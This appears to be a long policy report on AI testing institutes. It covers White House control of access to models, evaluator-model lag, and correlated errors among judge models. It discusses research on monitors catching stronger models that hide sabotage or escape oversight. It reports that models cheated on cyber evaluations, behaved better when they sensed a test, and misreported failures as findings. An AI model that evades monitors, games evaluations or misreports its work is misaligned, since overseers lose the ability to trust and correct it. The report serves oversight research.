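Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their models from AISI. If the reports are correct, Cairncross would help run the American tester and could also influence whether other governments can test. The American tester might then never publish a finding that the White House disliked, and AISI might not have had the chance to reach the same finding independently.

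### Is White House control so bad?

Supporters of the move have a case. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. The Associated Press also reports the view that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Even an independent testing centre isn't much use if nobody in power listens to it. If CAISI found that a model could help someone build a weapon, it would help if its staff could report this the same day to people able to act on it.

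Critics also fear that the administration could alter or mute findings out of deference to the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but once a centre stops publishing, outsiders can no longer notice if someone does.

Some of the silence may be because detailed results about cyberattacks and biological weapons are sensitive, or because a small staff under three leaders in a year has fallen behind. But an institute can publish its conclusions while keeping its methods secret. AISI handles the same kinds of results and publishes summaries without the dangerous details, and in July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of a Chinese model's cyber abilities.

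The Associated Press compares the centre with the American road safety regulator, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. The regulator can buy its cars from a dealer, whereas a body that tests AI models before deployment has to persuade companies to give it access. It also has to convince everyone else that it would disclose what it found.

In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. His AI task force went further on 9 October, telling developers they must report security incidents involving their models. These reports are useful, but they cover only failures that a company has already noticed, and independent testing is meant to find those it has missed.

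### What a government's own model would have changed

In September 2026 AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1, the model it needed to test, so having its own evaluator model would not have helped. Holding a copy of the previous model, Mythos 5, on a government server would have helped a little. AISI could have kept studying the July behaviour for as long as it liked, but it would have learned little about whether Mythos 5.1 still behaved that way. The White House objected to lending Britain access through a server, so it would surely have objected more strongly to sending it the new weights.

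The earlier block on releases to foreign nationals is a better argument for a British evaluator model. AISI's staff use American models as tools, and a similar order could cut off their access to the newest ones even if nobody intended to interfere with testing. An institute with an adequate model on its own machines could keep testing whatever it was still allowed to examine. That risk is real and worth guarding against, though it is different from the one that materialised in September.

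A government-held model might do even less in the United States. CAISI had access to the models it audited, and there is no sign that a supplier cut off its tools. It lacked stable leadership and, apparently, the freedom to publish. A state-owned evaluator model would have belonged to the same administration that fired the director and now wants the staff closer to the White House. Officials who could block a report could also decide which questions the model was used to investigate.

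Rules about the institution would address this more directly. Congress could give the director a fixed term, allow dismissal only for cause, and require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation by a deadline, with a classified annex for dangerous details. A determined president could still get around these rules, but interference would be more visible because failing to publish a report would break the law.

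The two records also suggest that having more than one government tester is valuable. While CAISSI was silent, AISI told the public about the July attacks and about GPT-6 Astra's conduct in simulations, both of which concerned American models. If the September hold had become permanent, there might have been no early findings from either government about the world's most capable models. Britain's access therefore matters to Americans too, and that may be the best argument a British minister can make in Washington.

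### What record would show that voluntary access is enough

The record gives some support to relying on developers' goodwill. Over nearly three years, developers gave AISI dozens of models, let it switch off filters and attack their internal monitors, and kept working with it after an accident that was partly AISI's fault. The one known interruption was short. A defender could say that cooperation faltered under pressure but resumed sooner than Congress could have held a hearing.

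But one recovery is thin evidence, and further successful tests would add less to it than the same number of independent trials, because one request can affect many tests at once. A single White House request in September covered two companies and every new model they had. Suppose that the frontier companies produced 60 models over the next three years and AISI got every one on time. If these were independent trials, a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) would put the true rate of refusal below 5%, with 95% confidence. But if those three years were calm, we might learn little more about the next political dispute from 60 tests than from ten.

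The cases to watch are those in which somebody powerful would prefer that the testing didn't happen. One would be a company postponing a release, at real cost, because of what government testers found. Another would be AISI's access continuing unchanged during a new dispute between London and Washington, perhaps about trade or defence. A third would be the American centre publishing a report that embarrassed a leading American company, and the centre's director still having the job a year later. A change of president in January 2029 will also test cooperation, because the present arrangement depends heavily on the White House.

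AISI could make the record much easier to judge by publishing a log of its access. For each model, the log would give the dates when AISI asked for it, the testers had it working, the company's own staff began to use it, and the company released it. It would also list what AISI requested but did not get, such as the model's reasoning or permission to fine-tune. Companies might object that this would reveal models they hadn't announced, but AISI could publish each entry after a six-month delay. CAISI could do the same if the administration let it publish.

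Such a log would also show how many frontier models there were in total, and so what share of them testers had received. If testers had received nearly all of them before the company's own staff relied on them, including models never released to customers, a law would add fairly little beyond insurance. Voluntary testing would look much weaker if access usually began a week before release and excluded models the company kept for itself, even if the log recorded no open refusals.

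A second hold, even a brief one, would count heavily against the voluntary approach. Britain can reasonably treat the September 2026 interruption as a misunderstanding between allies, but if it happened again, Britain would have to assume that its testers will see American models only when it suits the US government, and plan its testing accordingly.

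## How far behind the frontier an evaluator's model can be

An institute that lost its rented tools would have to judge more capable systems with a model it could run itself, most likely an open-weight one. The gap between models is usually measured as capability lag, the number of months by which a model trails the best model of its day. Estimates from 2026 put the leading open-weight models roughly three to eight months behind. But those estimates measure how well models solve problems, and an evaluator often has to judge how another model solved them.

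### CAISI's measurement of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and concluded that it trailed the frontier by about eight months. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks (sets of test tasks) in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The two non-public benchmarks were PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen.

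CAISI scored the results with a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. Each model gets one number for its ability, θ, and each task gets one number for its difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e<sup>δ−θ</sup>), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI found the numbers that best fitted all the results, giving the five domains equal weight, and put them on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260, which makes its odds of success about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To express the lag in months, CAISI fitted trend lines through the best American and Chinese models over time.

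A single ability score doesn't show how much the gap between two models varies by task. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, so an institute that used DeepSeek to check mathematical answers might notice no lag. But on PortBench DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, and on a set of hard hacking challenges the scores were 32% and 71%.

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own figures showed a smaller lag, putting the model level with American models that were only two months old. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as putting the lag at three to six months. CAISI says its own estimate differs because DeepSeek chose benchmarks on which its model did well, whereas CAISI had committed to its own set in advance. But outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of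 the tasks. A sceptic could also point out that CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China.

An analysis of 17 benchmarks suggests that the choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* found open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. The private figure is probably the better guide for an evaluator, because a model's training data may include public questions or close copies of them but can't include transcripts an institute has yet to collect.

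Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) against measuring every model in history with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. In CAISI's comparison, for example, all four models scored at least 90% on all three mathematics tests, so those tests barely distinguished between them.

### Newer estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index limited to cyber abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on AISI's own hacking tests. The most recent estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts the days that open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier.

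| Estimate | Open-weight model | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
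| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

The last two rows give a rough estimate of how far avoiding Chinese models would set an institute back. If it chose Amazon's model over Moonshot AI's Kimi, it would be nearly three months further behind the frontier.

AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. But much of an evaluator's work in reading a transcript is following a long chain of steps, so the longer lag may be more relevant. For models from most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap on its tests has narrowed.

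Months are a poor unit for comparing abilities because the frontier advances at an uneven pace. The average lag of four months that Epoch AI reports for open-weight models corresponds to 8 points on its index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released about eight months apart. An open-weight model could stay four months behind while the gap in ability widened, if the leading companies began to progress faster.

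*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* does not give a lag in months, but it describes the difference in ability more concretely. It covers a model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026. One test, ExploitBench, gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and measured how far it could get towards using each one in an attack. Kimi scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. On an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, they achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which Kimi did not achieve on any flaw.

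The institutes also tested Kimi on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The most capable closed models finished in six or seven attempts out of ten. A model can therefore be three months behind the frontier in first completing a task but much further behind in completing it reliably, and an institute needs reliability from a model that will judge thousands of transcripts. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks, which is convenient for a tester.

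Renting avoids most of the lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score with GPT-6 Astra. An institute could test any of these companies' models with a rival's model of about the same ability, as long as the rival kept providing access.

### The lag on the day of the test

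These estimates compare open-weight models with models that companies have already released, but pre-deployment testers have to judge newer ones. OpenAI was already measuring Astra's hacking abilities while it still described the model as upcoming, and the early results were strong enough that it could not rule out its highest risk rating. The lead time can be short, as when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 and OpenAI published its safety documentation on 17 November. But if a company uses a model internally for three months before release, an auditor who examines it at the start of that period needs an evaluator model three months more advanced than these estimates imply.

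An evaluator's model also falls further behind while it is in use. Suppose an open-weight model is four months behind the frontier when it is released, and an institute spends two months fine-tuning and checking it, then freezes it for six months to keep results comparable. During the freeze, its lag grows from six months to twelve behind released models, and from nine to fifteen behind models still three months from release. These durations are illustrative, but they suggest that an institute could gain more by replacing its evaluator quickly than by waiting for a slightly better open-weight model.

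### Jobs in which the lag costs little

The models audited in AISI's hardest hacking test were almost certainly better hackers than any model AISI could have downloaded, but this gap hardly affected the headline result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

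A program doesn't need to understand an attack to check whether an agent has taken over a network. Most of the skill went into the test, which AISI built over five months with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. A government with good engineers and a mediocre evaluator model could have obtained the same scores.

The scores have limits that a better evaluator model wouldn't remove. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also describes a setup mistake that gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, like that of an attacker who already had a foothold.

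A program's verdict is also more trustworthy when the model succeeds than when it fails. GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed because it lacked the ability or, as AISI acknowledges, because it needed more time or different prompts. A model that was hiding its ability would have had the same scores of zero. Success can mislead too, because a program that checks only the final state of the network may count a cheat as a solution, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone still has to read the transcripts to catch cheating and to see how the models worked. AISI's most striking observation was that both Astra models carried out original security research instead of applying known techniques. A judge that didn't know the field well enough to recognise a new technique would have missed this.

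An older model can also play an ordinary user, since most real users are less capable than a frontier model. The risk is that the older model will produce an implausible file or error message, which may alert a capable audited model that it is being tested. The audited model may then behave better than it otherwise would, so a weak evaluator will tend to make audited models look safer than they are.

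An attacker's job falls somewhere in between. If a downloaded model gets past a company's safeguards, the finding matters because any criminal could download the same model. If it fails, the institute has learned only that the safeguards can resist this attacker.

### Catching a stronger model that is hiding something

The lag should matter most when the evaluator has to notice what a more capable model is trying to conceal. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much it matters. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Houdini, tries to escape oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to prevent it. They tested up to 14 models in both roles, calculated how often each Guard beat each Houdini, and rated each model's skill in each role separately. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability,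 measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

The researchers expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below a threshold *g*<sub>1</sub>, skill stays at its minimum, *E*<sub>1</sub>. Above a higher threshold *g*<sub>2</sub>, a model already plays as well as possible. Between the two, a model with general ability *g* has skill *E*<sub>1</sub> + α(*g* − *g*<sub>1</sub>), where α is the number of points of game skill gained per point of general ability. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game, where the better models had found the perfect strategy and further ability didn't help.

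If a grading job is easy enough that last year's models already do it perfectly, an institute loses nothing by using one. If skill at the job rises slowly with general ability (a small α), a large gap in general ability becomes a small gap in skill. A model whose general ability is below the lower threshold is no use for the job, however cheap it is.

The four oversight games produced very different estimates for a Guard whose general ability is 400 points below the Houdini's:

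| Game | The Guard's job | What more ability does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must find the hidden killer among them by talking and voting | Helps both sides, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden fault in a program | Helps both sides, the saboteur more | 10.0% |
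| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Helps the monitor but not the escaping AI | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins.

The percentages describe chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed. Engels and colleagues report the success rate for whichever number of checks works best. A chain can have just one check, so if the fitted lines are right, an institute that used its old model to check the new one directly could do no better than these figures. The lines also extend far beyond the data. The strongest and weakest models in the study were 274 points apart, so none of the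 games covered a 400-point gap.

The game Backdoor Code most resembles checking whether a model would sabotage research. The Houdini alters a solution to a competition-level programming problem so that it gives a wrong answer on one secret input but still passes the ordinary tests. The Guard reviews the result five times and goes with the majority verdict. At low levels of ability the game favours the Guard, since even the strongest Houdinis rarely win more than half their games against the weakest Guards. As both players improve, the Houdini gains faster than the Guard.

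That gain came from stronger Houdinis producing more altered programs that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those written by weaker models. Somewhat reassuringly, the gain may not continue, since today's frontier models could presumably write a working backdoor nearly every time. An evaluator would most need to know whether frontier models have since become better at disguising backdoors, but the study can't show this because its strongest model was a version of GPT-4o.

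Wargames has the lowest figure even though only the monitor benefits from greater ability. Presumably the monitor starts so far behind that it must improve a lot before it wins often. Another language model narrated the game and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the result may partly reflect that model's bias toward certain stories. In all four games, the Houdinis deceived because their prompts told them to. Engels and colleagues warn that real backdoors can spread across many files, and that an AI that can role-play an escape might not be able to carry one out.

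### What a gap in skill means in practice

The study converts ratings into chances of winning with the Elo formula from chess. If the weaker side is *d* points behind, its expected score is 1/(1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>). Suppose an audited model hides sabotage in each of 100 transcripts and the evaluator model reads them all. Suppose also that each transcript is a separate game, which the evaluator wins if it notices the sabotage.

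- At 100 points behind, 10<sup>0.25</sup> is about 1.78, and the evaluator catches 1/2.78, or 36 of the 100.
- At 200 points, 10<sup>0.5</sup> is about 3.16, and it catches 24.
- At 400 points, 10<sup>1</sup> is 10, and it catches 9.

Even an evaluator with the same rating as the model it evaluates would miss half the cases, since the formula gives 50% when the ratings are equal. If the institute only wants to know whether the model ever sabotages research, catching 9% of cases is plenty. For a live monitor that has to stop a single attack, 9% and 36% are both far too low.

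The gap in this formula is in skill at the particular job, which may be larger or smaller than the gap in general ability. The 9% here is close to the 9.4% in Wargames only by coincidence, because Wargames assumes a 400-point gap in Chatbot Arena scores for its estimate.

CAISI's scale is even easier to misuse, since it also multiplies odds by ten every 400 points and CAISI labels its scores "Elo". Its points measure the odds of solving a fixed task, such as a mathematics problem, where no opponent is trying to hide the answer. DeepSeek's 460-point deficit to GPT-5.5 would give an expected score of about 7% in the formula above, but this doesn't mean that DeepSeek would catch GPT-5.5's sabotage 7% of the time. Nobody has published a conversion from CAISI's points to skill at catching another model, and it would probably differ for each kind of concealment.

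### Making up the difference

The cheapest way to compensate for a weaker model is to spend more compute on each judgement. AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when testers raise their compute limits, and a downloaded model can be cheap to run for longer. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack, at advertised prices, cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. An institute could have the cheaper model read every transcript many times for the price of one reading by the stronger model.

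How the institute combines those readings strongly affects how many faults it catches. Suppose each reading catches a fault 24% of the time, independently of the others. If the institute investigates whenever any of five readings raises an alarm, it will catch 75% of faults. If it follows the majority, as the Guards in Backdoor Code did, it will catch only 9%, which is worse than reading once. Investigating every alarm would also give people more false alarms to sort through. In practice, the readings wouldn't be fully independent, because a model that doesn't understand a trick the first time may well miss it every time. In AISI's test, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of the attack and then stalled, although it had compute left.

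Fine-tuning for one job could help more, because the institute doesn't need its evaluator to be good at everything. Training on expert-graded transcripts could improve its grading even if its general capabilities stayed just as far behind the frontier. *ANCHOR*'s specially trained auditor is encouraging, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the training. But the evaluator might learn to recognise only the older faults in its training examples. It could then score very well on the institute's own checks and still miss a kind of deception that only newer models are capable of.

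Human experts can supply judgement that the evaluator lacks, but they can't read everything, so they are most useful for checking what the evaluator lets through. Suppose it clears 6,000 transcripts, and experts read 300 of these at random and find nothing wrong. The rule of three used earlier then gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the cleared transcripts, or 60, are faulty. That would show that sabotage is rare, but a sample of this size would probably miss a single planted backdoor. The estimate also depends on the experts recognising sabotage when they see it, which may become less likely as models take on research that few people can follow.

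Unlike the other remedies, access to the audited model's internals changes what the evaluator can see. A useful probe or a round of fine-tuning can expose something that a clever model left out of its answers, however old the evaluator's own model is. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight to favour the Guard from the start, and access to internals is probably the most direct way to do that. If it were worth 200 points in the earlier example, it would shrink a 400-point gap to 200 and raise the catch rate from 9% to 24%. But the experiments on internal tools gave mixed results, and the institute would need the developer's cooperation or a legal right to use such tools.

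An institute can sometimes avoid the need for judgement altogether by giving the audited model a research task whose correct result the institute knows but has kept secret, then having a program compare the model's result with the correct one. Repeated errors that favoured the model's freedom from oversight would be suspicious even if the evaluator couldn't find the faulty line of code. This would take a lot of preparation, as Zero Energy did, and a model might still behave differently on research whose answer nobody knows. It would still be a sensible use of expert time, because a known answer doesn't go out of date when the next model arrives.

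### An experiment to find the largest tolerable lag

An institute could measure the largest lag it can accept instead of guessing from benchmarks. It would need a recent frontier model that its developer had trained to commit and hide particular kinds of sabotage, and an unaltered copy of that model. The two models would produce a large set of transcripts, and only the experimenters would know which ones contained sabotage.

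The institute would then give the same transcripts to a series of evaluator models, one level with the audited model and others 3, 6, 9, 12 and 18 months behind. Each would get the same prompts and compute. The series should include models from at least two developers at every age, because an evaluator related to the audited model might make errors unrelated to age. The institute would set every evaluator to raise false alarms on, say, 1% of the clean transcripts, since an evaluator that flags everything would otherwise have a perfect catch rate. With 300 faulty transcripts, the institute could measure a catch rate of around 90% to within about 3.5 percentage points.

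A government evaluator should run separate trials for grading hacking attempts, finding sabotage in research code, and monitoring a run as it happens. It would set a minimum catch rate for each job before seeing any results. The largest tolerable lag for each job would be the age of the oldest models that still clearly exceeded that minimum. The evaluator could then repeat the trials with more readings, fine-tuning or internal access to see how many months of lag each remedy offsets.

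The experiment needs an evaluator with no lag for comparison. If even the newest model misses most of the sabotage, the job is too hard for current models, and paying for a newer evaluator won't solve the problem. Planted faults may be easier to find than ones a model develops by itself, so a good result would set an upper limit on performance on real faults. The institute would have to repeat the experiment every year or so with a new audited model, because a six-month lag in 2027 may cover a much larger difference in ability than it did in 2026.

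If models nine or twelve months behind the frontier still caught research sabotage at a similar rate, an institute could safely rely on a downloaded model and replace it once or twice a year. If the catch rate collapsed at three months, the institute would need to hold or rent a recent closed model to detect sabotage, but could keep the downloaded model for grading that a program or an older model can do.

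## Whether a separate model gives independent judgement

Owning an evaluator model frees a government from the developer's control, but the evaluator may still overlook the same faults as the developer's own model. It can share errors with the model it audits, and so accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. It can also share errors with another judge, in which case the second opinion adds little. AISI's sabotage study used one Claude model to test others and had no second evaluator that could have revealed either problem. Other researchers have measured both problems, mostly on quiz questions and choices between two answers.

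### How judges treat their own work and their relatives' work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. It matters in testing because an evaluator model may have to check its own work, which still contains mistakes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that six models attempted real work tasks from Epoch AI and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In a pilot experiment the month before, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An evaluator that overrates its own work is unlikely to catch such a mistake when it checks its report.

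Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models ranked their own medical answers more favourably than other judges did. But no physician graded the answers, so some of the preferences may have been correct.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) dealt with much of this problem by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. The study used four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and collected 9,312 judgements on pairs of answers. No model judged its own answers, only those of other models in its own family and in the other families. A simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. The corrected method found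 a bias of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points in all four families. Gemma answers, for example, got 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% from the other three.

The same judges had a worse fault, which was that swapping the order of the two answers changed which one won in 55.4% of cases. Awuni and colleagues averaged over both orders, so this doesn't explain the family bias, but it means that disagreement between judges is often noise rather than a sign that one noticed something the other missed.

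A judge can favour a model from another company too. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each model by the overlap in their mistakes on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so the researchers counted only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce.

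All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves. A moderate correlation remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

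Whether a judge model overrates or underrates another model depends on which is stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Judges underrated stronger models because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they would have got wrong themselves. An institute with an old evaluator should therefore expect it to criticise the newest models unfairly at times, as well as miss some faults. A developer would quickly point out the unfair criticism but would have less reason to mention the missed faults.

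### Errors that cross company lines

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

Two models from the same developer were more alike, but only by 2.2 percentage points on the Stanford leaderboard and 6.6 on the other. On the Stanford leaderboard, accuracy mattered more than developer, and an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added about 5.5 points. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, even though they compared each model only with models from other developers. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but they share a larger proportion of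 those mistakes with other models.

Newer judges also make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Under a standard formula from survey sampling, *k* judges with an average correlation *r* are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, so Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

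Each of the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different companies: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel's worth to 1.9 votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. As a panel, the three were worth 1.4 independent votes. The error correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07.

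Part of the frontier figure may come from mistakes in the benchmark. If a reference answer is wrong, every good judge will disagree with it, and the study will record a shared error. If 4.5% of the reference answers were wrong and two judges made independent mistakes on 4% of items, both would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.5. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference answers at random and found that the correlation hardly changed. But they ran this check on small models that were wrong on more than a third of items, where a few bad reference answers make little difference. They used the second version of RewardBench, which Kohli had avoided because language models supplied some of its reference answers.

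Bad reference answers are a less convincing explanation for Kohli's result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed.

### What a second judge adds

Suppose that each of two judges misses a flaw with probability *p*, and that their misses have correlation *r*. If the misses were independent, both judges would miss with probability *p*². By definition, the correlation is the amount by which the true joint probability exceeds *p*², divided by the largest possible excess, *p*(1 − *p*), which occurs when the two always miss together. Rearranging gives

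P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.2, a single judge misses 20 of every 100 flaws. The table shows how many a pair would miss if the correlations measured in other tasks also held for finding flaws.

| Correlation of misses | Example | Flaws that both judges miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully independent judges | 4 |
| 0.39 | Average pair in Kohli's panel | 10 |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 12 |
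| 0.56 | Average pair of frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues | 13 |
| 1 | Identical judges | 20 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second judge catches 8 flaws that the first one missed, half as many as an independent judge would catch. An institute that assumed independence would report that both judges missed about 4 flaws in 100, when they actually missed 12.

A less accurate second judge can be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors overlap less with the first judge's. On RewardBench, a frontier judge was wrong about 8% of the time and a small open-weight judge about 34%. With an error correlation of 0.07, the formula, adjusted for unequal error rates, implies that both would be wrong on 3.6% of items. Two frontier judges with a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong on 4.8%. But the mixed pair would disagree on 35 items out of 100, compared with only 6 for the frontier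 pair, and someone has to settle each disagreement. The small model's independence also partly reflects its unreliability, since a judge that answered at random would have perfectly independent errors.

The results for larger panels are similarly mixed. Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the panel's effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 on RewardBench, but its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Kohli found that the best single judge equalled or beat the whole panel's majority verdict.

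These comparisons use majority votes, in which weak judges can outvote a strong one. If an institute instead investigates every alarm, an extra judge can't cause it to miss anything.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Companies train their models on much of the same public text. If the web repeats a falsehood, or contains few examples of a certain kind of sabotage, models from every company are likely to have the same error or gap. Shared training data is probably the most important cause, but also the hardest to test, because most developers don't disclose what they train on.

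Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, using the probability the judge gave to each successive piece of the text. Text from a model in the judge's own family was about twice as predictable, and accounting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the bias. If it does, a developer's model might accept a faulty argument more readily when another model from the same family has written it in the family's usual style.

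Similar training methods may also contribute. Goel and colleagues found that errors converged more strongly among models that had been through instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Changing the network design didn't seem to help much. Hossain and colleagues tried to produce the effect by training three small models on preferences, but the correlation between them fell slightly. They trained for only 100 steps on about 200 examples, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models, which take months of work.

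All models tend to fail on harder questions, but this explained at most about a third of the shortfall in Kohli's data.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation, in which a strong model writes training examples for a weaker one, can save a developer a lot of money. The weaker model learns to imitate the answers, including the wrong ones. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judge models consistently favoured models that had learned from the judge or from a model related to it. The bias was greater when the relationship was closer and when a larger share of the training data came from the related model.

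Suppose an institute downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to find sabotage, using transcripts that Claude has graded. If Claude misses 20% of the sabotage, the training set will contain those transcripts labelled as clean, and the new judge will learn to pass similar sabotage. The better it learns, the more closely its grades will match Claude's. The institute would own the judge and could run it indefinitely on a closed network, but would have gained almost no independence from Anthropic's model. Using human experts to grade the transcripts would avoid this but take longer.

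A state that trained its own model would face the same temptation on a larger scale. Frontier models can supply cheap examples of good reasoning, coding and refusals, and a public project with a limited budget would have a strong reason to train on those examples. Even if it didn't, any recent copy of the web contains a lot of text that commercial models wrote. The state could use older text and keep records of where everything came from, so that its testers would at least know which company's blind spots to look for.

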